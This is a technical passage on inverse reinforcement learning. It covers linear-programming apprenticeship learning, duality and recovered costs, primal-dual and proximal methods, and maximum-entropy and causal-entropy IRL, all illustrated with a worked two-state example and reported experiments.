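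The results still depend heavily on the choice of features. Those in the table use features trained to help predict the next state. On quadruped jump, the method scored 799 with these features and 151 with features trained to predict the action between two states. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot in general ensure that the learned features span the expert's reward, but they offer the returns as evidence that the features were rich enough on these tasks. The main version also learns a deterministic policy, which suits these demonstrations because the expert was deterministic. In the two-state world, however, no deterministic policy spends 62.5% of its discounted time in A. A randomised version did about as well on several tasks and worse on others.

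## Linear programs and the Lagrangian that contains the cost

MWAL has to solve an MDP in each round of its game. Syed and colleagues showed in 2008 that the same game can be written as a single linear program if the apprentice chooses occupancies instead of a mixture of policies. They called the method LPAL, for linear programming apprenticeship learning.

Let $c_1,\dots,c_k$ be known cost functions on state-action pairs, and suppose that the true cost is a weighted average of them with unknown weights. Write $\rho_E$ for the expert's occupancies. In terms of costs, LPAL solves

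$$\min_{\rho,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c_i(s,a)\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,k,$$

where $\rho$ must also satisfy the Bellman flow constraints. The number $\varepsilon$ is the apprentice's worst excess over the expert on any of the $k$ costs, and the program pushes it as low as it will go. It is never above zero at the optimum, because $\rho=\rho_E$ is one of the choices. The ratio formula then turns the optimal $\rho$ into an ordinary policy.

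In the two-state world, let one cost be 1 in A and 0 in B, and let the other be 0 in A and 1 in B. If the apprentice spends a share $x$ of its discounted time in A, the constraints are $x-5/8\le\varepsilon$ and $5/8-x\le\varepsilon$, so the best value is $\varepsilon=0$ at $x=5/8$. Every policy with that share solves the program. These are the same policies that matched the state indicators before, from the one that never leaves B to the one that always switches out of A. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it would return one of these two extremes, while the expert lies between them.

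### Speed, and a failure on the road

Syed and colleagues timed LPAL on gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's. They gave every method the expert's exact feature expectations and measured how long each took to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's value. They ran three variants of MWAL, which differed in how they solved the MDP in each round. The times are in seconds, averaged over ten trials on a desktop computer.

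| Grid | Features | LPAL | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, linear program each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 64 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 47 |
| 48 by 48 | 64 | 8.6 | 35 | 61 | 792 |
| 48 by 48 | 2,304 | 11 | 1,402 | 2,321 | 1,128 |
| 256 by 256 | 64 | 589 | 1,470 | 1,874 | 29,989 |

LPAL's speed advantage depends mostly on the number of features. On the largest grid, with 64 features, it was only two and a half times as fast as the best MWAL variant. On the 48 by 48 grid, with one feature per cell, it was at least a hundred times as fast. LPAL's running time fell slightly at the highest feature counts, perhaps because extra constraints can make a linear program easier to solve. The MWAL variant that called the solver in every round took over eight hours on the largest grid, which Syed and colleagues attribute to the overhead of each call.

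The expert in these gridworlds was optimal for the true reward. Syed and colleagues also tested experts that were not optimal, using a driving simulator with separate rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Each of the three experts was perfect on a different reward and mediocre on the other two. Both algorithms matched each expert on its speciality. Syed and colleagues then scored the same policies under 10,000 random weightings of the rewards.

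| Expert's speciality | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

(The random weights can't have summed to one, since even a perfect driver would then average at most 6.7. If all three weights came from the same distribution, this only rescales the table.)

Both algorithms beat the experts, but LPAL gained less, despite having the same theoretical guarantee as MWAL. No policy can drive faster than the fast expert, so the worst-case advantage over that expert is zero. Once a policy matches the expert's speed and does no worse on the other two rewards, reducing collisions further does not improve the linear program's objective. Syed and colleagues described this as a failure to break ties well. MWAL plans for a weighted sum of all three rewards in every round, which probably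 explains why it kept improving on the other two, although no theorem guarantees this. A designer could break the ties by fixing $\varepsilon$ at its best value and running a second program that minimises the sum of the costs.

### Pricing the constraints

LPAL returns a policy but not a cost. However, solving its linear program also yields a multiplier for each constraint, and these multipliers define a cost.

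The constraint on cost $c_i$ has a multiplier $w_i\ge 0$, so the Lagrangian contains the term $\varepsilon(1-\sum_i w_i)$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be any real number, the minimum over $\varepsilon$ is $-\infty$ unless the multipliers sum to one. The multipliers are therefore the adversary's weights from the game, and they define the cost $c_w=\sum_i w_i c_i$. If there is one indicator cost for each state-action pair, $c_w$ can assign a separate cost to every pair.

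The flow constraints need multipliers too, one number $u(s)$ per state. Write $(Pu)(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,u(s')$ for the average of $u$ over the next state. Multiplying each flow equation's discrepancy by $u(s)$, adding the results and collecting everything that multiplies $\rho$ gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\big[c_w+\gamma Pu-u\big](s,a)+(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)\,u(s)-\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,c_w(s,a).$$

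The expert's occupancies satisfy the flow equations as well, so the middle term equals $\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,[u-\gamma Pu](s,a)$. Substituting this leaves

$$L(\rho,u,w)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\big[c_w+\gamma Pu-u\big](s,a).$$

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021) built their method on this function in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*. They scale $u$ by $1-\gamma$, whereas here $u$ is a total discounted cost. The function is bilinear, meaning it is linear in $\rho$ when $u$ and $w$ are fixed and linear in $(u,w)$ when $\rho$ is fixed.

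The bracket is the reduced cost of the pair $(s,a)$. If $u(s)$ is the lowest total cost achievable from $s$, the reduced cost is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others.

To get the dual, minimise $L$ over all $\rho\ge 0$ with $u$ and $w$ fixed. If any pair has a negative reduced cost, piling occupancy onto that pair drives $L$ to $-\infty$. If none does, the best choice is to keep $\rho$ at zero wherever the reduced cost is positive, and only the expert's term survives. The dual program is therefore

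$$\min_{u,w}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\big[c_w+\gamma Pu-u\big](s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_w+\gamma Pu-u\ge 0,$$

with non-negative weights $w$ that sum to one. (The sign has flipped, so the smallest value of this program is minus the best $\varepsilon$.)

For fixed weights, the optimal value function of $c_w$ is a best choice of $u$, and the objective becomes the expert's expected cost minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. This difference is the expert's regret, and the dual minimizes it over the costs in the class. By strong duality, the smallest regret equals $v^*$, the largest margin over the expert that the apprentice can guarantee under every cost in the class. The apprentice can therefore improve on the expert under every cost only if no cost in the class makes the expert optimal.

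### Which costs the dual returns

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros proved that if the expert is optimal for the true cost, a weight vector $w$ solves the dual if and only if the expert is optimal under $c_w$. In that case, $u$ is the optimal value function, at least in states where a run can start. Ng and Russell's linear program also searches for rewards that make the expert optimal, but it starts from a known policy with one labelled action per state. The dual uses only the expert's occupancies, so the expert may randomise or make choices that depend on the past.

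The true weights are among the solutions, but nothing in the program distinguishes them from the rest. For example, an expert in the two-state world who switches once and then stays in B is optimal under every weighting that gives A at least as high a cost as B. This includes equal weights, which make the cost constant.

For the running example's expert, who randomises in both states, there is only one solution. If A's weight exceeds B's by $d$, the best policy is "switch once, then stay" and the expert's regret is $d/8$. If B's weight exceeds A's by $d$, the best policy never leaves A and the regret is $3d/8$. The regret is zero only when the weights are equal. The recovered cost is therefore 1/2 everywhere, the value function is 1 in both states, and every reduced cost is $1/2+1/2-1=0$. Like every cost that makes this expert optimal, the recovered cost is flat, meaning that all policies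 have the same cost under it.

Adding features does not help. With one indicator cost for each of the four pairs, the dual can return costs of 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 0, in the usual order. These costs are also flat, although they seem to penalize leaving A.

When the expert is suboptimal for every cost in the class, Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros proved a weaker result: any apprentice policy is optimal under any dual cost. In the earlier example where the designer knows the signs, the two costs are 1 for being in A and −1 for being in B, and the expert's regret equals the apprentice's lead of 1/8 whatever the weights. The weighted costs differ only by a constant, so the choice of weights does not change which policies are optimal.

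The converse fails, since a policy that is optimal under the recovered cost need not be an apprentice policy. In the running example, a planner given only the flat cost may return "always stay". The apprentice policy therefore has to come from the primal variable $\rho$.

### Descending to the saddle point

Neither linear program is practical when there are too many states to list. Both have at least one constraint per state, and an approximate $\rho$ or $u$ will generally violate some of these constraints. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros therefore worked with the Lagrangian directly, minimising over $\rho$ and maximising over $u$ and $w$ at the same time.

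They write $\rho$ as a mixture of a modest number of fixed distributions over state-action pairs, with mixture weights $\theta$, and $u$ as a linear combination of fixed functions of the state, with coefficients $\lambda$. Because both are linear, the saddle-point problem stays convex in one player's variables and concave in the other's. The learner also has a simulator, which returns a random next state for any pair it asks about, and a batch of demonstrations, from which it estimates the expert's average $\hat c_i^E$ on each cost. Starting from equal mixture weights, equal cost weights and $\lambda=0$, every round makes three small updates from a few samples:

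1. Draw one of the fixed distributions, a pair from it and a next state. These give a noisy estimate of that distribution's average reduced cost. Multiply its weight in $\theta$ by a factor that shrinks as the estimate grows, and rescale $\theta$ to sum to one.
2. Estimate how far the current mixture violates the flow constraints, and move $\lambda$ a short step in the direction that penalises the violation more.
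3. Draw a pair $(s,a)$ from the current mixture, multiply each $w_i$ by $e^{\eta(c_i(s,a)-\hat c_i^E)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescale.

On average, the last update raises the weight of any cost on which the learner is doing worse than the expert, as MWAL does, but without solving an MDP. At the end, the algorithm averages $\theta$ over all rounds and applies the ratio formula.

This is stochastic mirror descent, a form of gradient descent whose steps suit the shape of the set being searched (here, weights that sum to one). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

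$$\text{cost}(\hat\pi)-\text{cost}(\pi_E)\le \varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}-v^*$$

under the true cost, where both costs are averages per step.

The term $\varepsilon$ accounts for the randomness of the samples and the limited number of rounds, so more samples and rounds make it smaller. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of fixed distributions and to $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$, and doesn't depend on the number of states. The number of expert trajectories is $8\log(4k/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. With $k=10$ costs, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 5,350 trajectories of 30 steps each.

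More work does not reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$. Its upper bound is $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of two terms. The first is the distance from the apprentice's occupancies to the nearest available mixture, multiplied by a constant $\beta\ge 2$. The second is the error in representing the value function of the policy the algorithm outputs, under that policy's worst cost. This error is harder to control because a designer can't know in advance which value function that will be. Under an additional condition on the features, the bound needs only the optimal value function for the dual cost, but the optimisation error triples.

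The multiplier on the occupancy misfit can make the bound uninformative. With $\gamma=0.99$, a misfit of 0.01 contributes 4 to the bound, but costs lie between −1 and 1, so two policies can differ by at most 2 per step. The paper acknowledges that the fixed distributions are also difficult to choose, since mixtures of them represent only a narrow class of policies. It suggests, among other options, using the occupancies of several easily obtained, imperfect experts and letting the algorithm improve on them. The experiments cover one simple tabular problem, and the paper calls them preliminary.

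### Updating the cost and the Q-function together

*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for occupancy features. It keeps two copies of the occupancies, $\rho$ and $d$, and requires them to be equal. The time spent in each state under $d$ must match the flow into that state under $\rho$. The constraint $d=\rho$ adds a multiplier for every state-action pair, and these multipliers form a Q-function, the expected total cost of taking an action in a state and continuing from there.

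The algorithm then uses the proximal-point method, which minimises the objective in steps and charges each step for moving away from the previous solution. The charges here are relative entropies, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They supply the curvature that a linear program lacks, so the best response to any cost and Q-function has a formula:

$$\pi_k(a|s)\propto \pi_{k-1}(a|s)\,e^{-\alpha Q(s,a)}.$$

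Actions with a high expected cost lose probability, at a rate set by $\alpha$. Substituting the best responses back into the Lagrangian eliminates both copies of the occupancies. In the tabular case, what remains to be maximised in round $k$ is

$$-\frac1\eta\log\sum_{s,a}\rho_{k-1}(s,a)\,e^{-\eta\,[c_w+\gamma PV-Q](s,a)}+(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)V(s)-\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,c_w(s,a),$$

where $V(s)=-\frac1\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_{k-1}(a|s)\,e^{-\alpha Q(s,a)}$ is a smoothed minimum of $Q$ over actions. The first term is a smoothed minimum too. The dual program forbids negative reduced costs outright, and this objective merely makes them expensive.

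The function is jointly concave in the cost weights and the Q-function, so one maximisation finds both. Earlier methods with guarantees updated the cost and evaluated the policy in separate steps. Viano and colleagues also explain why an ordinary mirror-descent step cannot replace the proximal step. When the cost is known, the objective is linear and the two methods coincide, but in imitation the cost depends on the policy. Mirror descent holds the cost fixed at its current value during a step, while the proximal step lets it adjust to the policy that the step produces.

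For a target error $\epsilon$, the guarantee requires on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ expert trajectories and $1/\epsilon^5$ transitions from the environment. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories and 32 times as many transitions. The theorem assumes that transition probabilities are linear in known features and that every policy produced during learning explores all directions of the feature space. In a tabular problem, this means that every policy must visit every state-action pair at least some fixed fraction of the time. That condition becomes harder to satisfy as the learner approaches a deterministic expert, which takes only one action in each state.

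In tabular environments, where Viano and colleagues could run the algorithm without approximations, it beat Ho and Ermon's adversarial method and IQ-Learn, which learns only a Q-function. With neural networks on two small control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, it did well, but not as well as IQ-Learn. It matched the expert on the video game Pong, learning from images with 200,000 expert samples, and on four simulated walking and running tasks. Those four tasks have continuous actions, which make the integral in the policy formula intractable, so Viano and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for that step, which the theory does not cover.

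A last experiment tested the recovered cost. The learner watched an optimal expert in a gridworld, and the experimenters then swapped the effects of "down" and "left", and of "up" and "right". The expert's policy and the imitator's both failed in the changed gridworld, but a new policy planned there with the recovered cost was optimal under the true cost. IRL is supposed to offer this benefit over imitation, but Viano and colleagues said they did not expect it in general, because their method does not address the fact that different costs can explain the same behaviour.

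### Adding information to escape flat costs

If demonstrations leave the cost undetermined, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, take it from a rough guess $\hat c$ at the cost. Inverse optimisation is the general problem of finding an objective that makes an observed decision optimal, and IRL is the case where the decision is an occupancy measure. Among the costs that make the expert optimal, they choose the one nearest to $\hat c$. For an imperfect expert they add the two considerations together and minimise

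$$\alpha\,\|c-\hat c\|_2^2+\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\big[c+\gamma Pu-u\big](s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+\gamma Pu-u\ge 0.$$

The second term is the dual objective from before, and $\alpha$ sets how much the guess counts. Each entry of the cost can now take any value between −1 and 1, so the cost no longer has to be a mixture of known features.

The two-state world shows how much the recovered cost depends on $\alpha$. Suppose the guess assigns a cost of 1/2 to every step in A and 0 to every step in B. Solving the problem by hand with $\alpha=0.5$ gives costs of 0.35, 0.55, 0.15 and −0.05, in the usual order. This cost is flat again, since every policy has a total cost of 0.35. It is the flat cost nearest to the guess, and any $\alpha$ below about 0.52 returns it. With $\alpha=1$, the costs are about 0.42, 0.52, 0.11 and −0.05, and "switch once, then stay" becomes the best policy. So the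 recovered cost distinguishes between policies only when $\alpha$ is large enough for the guess to override the claim that this expert is optimal. Junca and Leiva have no rule for choosing $\alpha$ and list it as an open problem.

They also state that the strict version, which requires an optimal expert, has no solution when the expert is suboptimal. That can't be right for the class of costs they use, because it contains the zero cost, which makes every expert optimal. The strict version therefore always has a solution, and for an expert like this one the solution is a flat cost.

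The main test is a shop that orders stock each period. The true parameters are an ordering cost of 3 per unit, a holding cost of 0.5 and a selling price of 15, and the best policy restocks to 14 units. The expert acts as if the ordering cost were 5 and the holding cost 8, and so keeps too little stock. Given this expert and an initial guess of 4, 2 and 14 for the three parameters, the method learned a policy that differs from the best one only at the five highest stock levels. It recovered parameters of 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The ordering cost moved towards the true value and the price barely moved, but the holding cost ended up further from the true value than the guess. The good initial guess probably accounts for much of the result.

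*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns rewards without a simulator or a known model. It estimates both the expert's occupancies and the transition probabilities from the demonstrations. With estimated transitions, the expert's own occupancies may violate the flow equations, so the method relaxes these to inequalities with some slack. It then keeps every reward for which the gap between the primal and dual values is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon_g$. These rewards form a polyhedron, a set defined by linear inequalities. With $N$ trajectories, the expert is optimal up to an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$, where $|S||A|$ is the number of state-action pairs. This result compares the expert only with policies that visit no pair more than $B$ times as often as the expert does, since the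 data contain little information about other policies.

Zero reward always belongs to this polyhedron. To avoid it, Kim, Zhang and colleagues sample some trajectories from a policy that is almost certainly bad, such as the uniform one, and use another linear program to choose the reward in the set that most widely separates that policy from the expert. In the two-state world with perfect data, this does not help at zero tolerance, because every reward in the set is flat and the separation is always zero. At a tolerance of 7/32, the set includes a reward of 1 for staying in B, which separates the expert from the uniform policy by 5/32, so a positive tolerance is useful here even without sampling error.

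A person's preference for one trajectory over another can also be added as a linear constraint on the reward, and requiring the preferred trajectory to score higher by a positive margin excludes the zero reward. On random problems with ten states and two actions, the linear programs generally recovered the optimal behaviour more accurately than a maximum-likelihood method. Adding preferences improved them further, especially when the feedback included the size of the difference. These problems were easy in one respect, because the same action was better by 0.1 in every state. The error bound is also weak at this scale. With 20-step demonstrations and $\gamma=0.95$, truncation alone adds at least 0.72 to the bound, while no two policies can differ by more than 2.

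When states and actions are continuous, like a robot's joint angles and torques, there are infinitely many reduced-cost constraints, one for each state-action pair. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) restrict the cost and the value function to combinations of finitely many basis functions and enforce the constraints only at randomly drawn pairs. Results from the scenario approach, which studies random constraint sampling, bound the probability that the solution violates a constraint outside the sample. The method also requires that small changes in the state or action have small effects on the cost and the dynamics.

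They exclude trivial costs by adding a linear equation that normalises the solution. This works well when the expert's occupancy is at a corner of the set of achievable occupancies, because informative costs exist and the equation only has to exclude the trivial ones. For the randomising expert in the two-state world, an equation that ruled out every flat cost would leave no exact solution, and the learner would have to decide how much error to attribute to the expert.

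## Maximum-entropy methods and learning the cost by dual ascent

The expert in the two-state world randomises in both states, which the linear programs can explain only by a flat cost or by errors on the expert's part. In maximum-entropy IRL, the agent instead minimises its expected cost minus its causal entropy $H$, so it mixes two actions of equal cost and still gives some probability to an action with a slightly higher cost. An expert who switches out of A three times in four can then be exactly optimal for a cost that is not flat.

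### The most random match

Many policies match the expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's matching requirement doesn't determine which one to use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity with Jaynes's 1957 principle of choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known facts. Any other choice expresses a preference that the facts don't support.

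Suppose the learner in the two-state world has to match only the expert's share of discounted time in A, which is 5/8. The matching policies range from one that never leaves B, with causal entropy 0.42, to one that always switches out of A, with causal entropy 0.24. The maximum, 0.56, lies between them, where the policy switches out of A with probability 3/4 and out of B with probability 1/4. This is exactly the expert's policy, because this expert happens to move to B with the same probability from either state, as the maximum-entropy policy does here.

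### Paths and random transitions

The 2008 method works with whole paths instead of policies. When moves always succeed, the highest-entropy distribution over paths $\zeta$ that matches the features is

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-c(\zeta)},$$

where $c(\zeta)$ is the total cost along the path and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7. Some earlier models had instead assigned probabilities action by action, according to the best cost achievable after each action. If three equally good routes join two places and two of them begin on the same road, such a model gives the third route probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The path model gives each of them 1/3.

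Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, each treated as a state. They fitted costs for 22 road and turn features on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
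|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The lead over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but small. (To save computation, the maximum-entropy model considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.)

A road network is nearly deterministic. For random transitions, the 2008 paper multiplied each path's weight by the probabilities of the transitions along it, which it presented as an approximation that holds when randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates the danger of this approximation with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A traveller can reach a goal by a longer, safe road, or take a shortcut that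 leads to the goal half the time and to disaster the other half. The goal has a cost of −1 and the disaster a cost of 100.

Ignoring discounting, the safe path has weight $e$, the lucky shortcut has weight $e/2$, and the disaster has negligible weight, so the formula gives the shortcut a probability of one third. A planner that averages over outcomes would compare an expected cost of 49.5 for the shortcut with −1 for the safe path and, even with an entropy bonus, would take the shortcut with a probability of about $10^{-22}$. Making the disaster worse would barely change the formula's prediction, because the disaster's weight is already close to zero. If a cautious expert took the shortcut once in a hundred trips, the path model could fit this only by adding a cost of about −3.9 for being on the safe road.

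Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, described the flaw as letting an agent choose its next state at a penalty of $\log P(s'|s,a)$. They maximised causal entropy instead. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole path is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising path entropy rewards an agent for seeking uncertain outcomes. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that the highest-entropy distribution over paths may not correspond to any policy in the real environment. The two methods agree when transitions are deterministic and the start state is fixed.

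Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on a pursuit game in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid and their moves often failed. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better.

### Deriving the softmax policy

The derivation is short in terms of occupancies. The problem is to minimise $-H(\rho)$ subject to the flow constraints and to $\rho=\rho_E$. The matching requirement has a multiplier for each state-action pair, the cost $c(s,a)$, and the flow equation for each state has a multiplier $V(s)$. Collecting terms as in the linear program gives

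$$L(\rho,V,c)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\big[c+\gamma PV-V\big](s,a)-H(\rho).$$

Only the entropy term is new. Its derivative with respect to $\rho(s,a)$ is $\log\frac{1}{\pi(a|s)}$, because the other contributions cancel. Setting the derivative of $L$ to zero gives

$$\big[c+\gamma PV-V\big](s,a)=\log\frac{1}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

The left side is the reduced cost, which in the linear program was zero for every optimal action. With entropy, every action has a positive reduced cost unless it is certain, and the rarer the action, the higher its reduced cost. Writing $Q=c+\gamma PV$ and requiring the probabilities in each state to sum to one gives

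$$\pi(a|s)=e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)},\qquad V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}.$$

The first equation is the softmax policy. The second defines the soft value function, and replacing its log-sum-exp with an ordinary minimum gives standard value iteration. If the learner matches only some features, the equations stay the same, but the cost is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that can now have either sign.

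Ziebart and colleagues derived the softmax policy in 2010 for tasks with a fixed number of steps. *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (Bloem and Bambos, 2014) extended it to the discounted setting used here. Gleave and Toyer reach the same equations by differentiating with respect to the policy, and note that the problem is not convex in that form. It is convex when written in terms of the occupancy $\rho$, because the constraints are linear in $\rho$ and $H$ is concave.

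### Dual ascent

For a fixed cost, let $\rho_c$ be the occupancies of the softmax policy and $V_c$ its soft value function. Substituting them into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

$$g(c)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)V_c(s)-\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

whose gradient is

$$\nabla g(c)=\rho_c-\rho_E.$$

The gradient is the learner's occupancies minus the expert's. Since $g$ is concave, the learner can maximise it by taking small steps uphill:

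1. Set every cost to zero.
2. Apply the soft value equation repeatedly until $V$ settles, and compute the softmax policy.
3. Follow that policy forward from the start distribution to find its occupancies.
4. Add a small multiple $\alpha$ of $\rho_c-\rho_E$ to the cost, and go back to step 2.

The cost of a state-action pair rises when the learner visits it more often than the expert does, and falls when the learner visits it less often. Step 2 converges because each pass multiplies the error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$. This argument fails for long-run average costs because they are not discounted. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) modified the transition probabilities so that the argument holds again. They applied the method to very large populations in which each agent responds to the overall distribution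 of the others, with malware spread and consumer choice as examples.

Substituting $\log\pi_c=V_c-Q$ and using the flow equations shows that the dual function is also the expert's average log-likelihood under the softmax policy, so dual ascent is maximum-likelihood estimation of the cost. Gleave and Toyer point out that dual ascent and maximum likelihood match only approximately with finite data, because the sampled transitions don't exactly follow the true probabilities. Maximum likelihood can also be used with costs that are nonlinear in their parameters, such as neural networks, but the maximum-entropy argument no longer justifies it.

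If the cost can be any table, the most likely policy copies the expert's action frequencies, which is behavioural cloning. To predict better than cloning, the method needs some restriction on the cost. In the taxi study, the 22 road features restricted the cost, so what the model learned about a left turn at one junction applied at every other.

### The two-state expert recovered

From zero cost, the softmax policy is the uniform policy, so the first gradient is

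$$\tfrac{1}{32}(7,\,-3,\,-5,\,1)$$

in the order of the occupancy table. The largest change makes staying in A more expensive, because the uniform policy does it too often.

Suppose first that the learner uses only the two state indicators. The gradient starts at 4/32 for A and −4/32 for B. Let $d$ be the cost of A minus the cost of B. The softmax policy moves to B from either state with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/2})$. With a step size of $\alpha=4$, $d$ rises from 0 to 1, 1.51, 1.79 and 1.95 in the first four rounds. It approaches $2\log 3$, about 2.20, where the probability of moving to B is 3/4 and the learner behaves exactly like the expert.

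With a cost of $2\log 3$ in A and zero in B, the soft values are 1.62 and −0.58. The dual function is $0.5\times1.62-0.625\times2.20=-0.56$, which is the negative of the expert's entropy, as strong duality requires.

The earlier methods gave different answers when they matched the same two features:

| Method | Probability of switching from A | Probability of leaving B | Cost of A minus cost of B |
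|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Projection method | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear program | 0.6 or 1 | 0 or 0.67 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.20 |

The linear program and the maximum-entropy method recover different costs from the same data only because they assume different things about the expert. An expert that minimises cost exactly mixes two actions only when the choice between them makes no difference. If the expert is instead a softmax agent, we can infer how much the choice matters from its three-to-one odds. The maximum-entropy cost must also be used with a planner that has the same entropy bonus. A planner without the bonus would switch to B once and stay there, spending only half its discounted time in A.

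Entropy makes the policy unique, but different costs can still produce the same policy. If the learner matches all four state-action pairs, dual ascent from zero approaches costs of 0.66, −0.22, −0.66 and 0.22. These differ from the state-only cost by a flat cost, so the softmax policy is again the expert's, even though they seem to penalise staying in A and reward switching out of it. Whether such differences matter depends on how the cost will be used, and in particular on whether the environment may change.

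### Deterministic experts have no finite cost

A softmax policy with finite costs gives every action positive probability, so it can match the expert's whole occupancy table only if the expert takes every action with positive probability in each state it visits. This condition is also sufficient when the expert visits every state, because $c(s,a)=\log\frac{1}{\pi_E(a|s)}$ is then a finite cost whose soft value is zero everywhere and whose softmax policy is $\pi_E$.

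Matching the deterministic expert, who switches once and then stays in B, requires moving to B with probability 1, and so an infinite $d$. Dual ascent raises $d$ without bound, by ever smaller amounts, so the policy converges to the expert's but the cost does not converge. With $\alpha=4$, $d$ reaches about 15 after 1,000 rounds, when the learner still chooses A about once in 2,000 moves.

Ziebart and colleagues assumed that all actions have positive probability and noted that allowing a small mismatch removes the need for this assumption. If the learner's time in A may differ from the expert's by 0.01, the recovered $d$ is 7.8, and if it may differ by only 0.001, $d$ is 12.4. The size of the cost then depends on the tolerance as well as on the expert. Allowing a mismatch is equivalent to penalising large costs, and the form of that penalty determines how the learner measures mismatch.

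Coarse features can hide the problem. An expert who always switches is also deterministic, but it spends 2/3 of its discounted time in A, which a stochastic policy can match. With state indicators as features, dual ascent stops at $d=2\log 2$, about 1.39, and a policy that moves to B with probability 2/3 from either state. The cost is finite and the features match exactly, but the learned policy leaves B only a third of the time, while the expert always leaves it.

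### What the softmax model assumes

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes the assumed expert as acting almost at random when the actions have similar values, but nearly always picking the best one when it is much better. This assumption suits experts who make unsystematic mistakes. In a simulated helicopter task, Ziebart and colleagues generated five hovering demonstrations by adding noise to a good controller's actions. Maximum-margin planning, which looks for a cost that makes the demonstrations better than the alternatives, did poorly because no cost made these noisy flights optimal. Because the cost was quadratic, the best controller for the maximum-entropy cost was guaranteed to do at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and it often did better.

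The method can also be justified without assuming that the expert is a softmax agent. Ziebart and colleagues proved that, over all experts with the given feature expectations, the maximum-causal-entropy policy minimises the worst-case log-loss, which is the average negative log-probability a policy assigns to the expert's actions. In the two-state world, this policy's loss is 0.56 for any expert who spends 5/8 of its discounted time in A. The projection method's policy never leaves B, so its loss is infinite if the expert ever does. The theorem justifies using the maximum-causal-entropy policy to predict the expert's actions, but it doesn't show that the multiplier is the expert's actual cost.

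The demonstrations also don't determine the scale of the cost. If the expert moves to B with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75, $d$ exactly doubles, because the method fixes the weight on entropy at 1. The same behavior could come from an expert who cares twice as much about avoiding A or from one who puts half as much weight on entropy.

The inferred cost also depends on the list of actions. If each state had two identical buttons for going to B, a learner with no preferences would go there two thirds of the time. The original expert's behaviour would then imply a $d$ of 0.81, not 2.20, even though nothing else about the world had changed. Splitting one manoeuvre into several similar actions affects the inferred cost in the same way. The expert's systematic mistakes are also a problem, because the model can only represent them as preferences.

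A linear program also finds its policy in one solve, while dual ascent, like MWAL, solves a planning problem in every round. This takes little compute when the states fit in a table, but for a walking robot, each round would mean training a neural network policy to convergence.

### Trust-region inverse reinforcement learning

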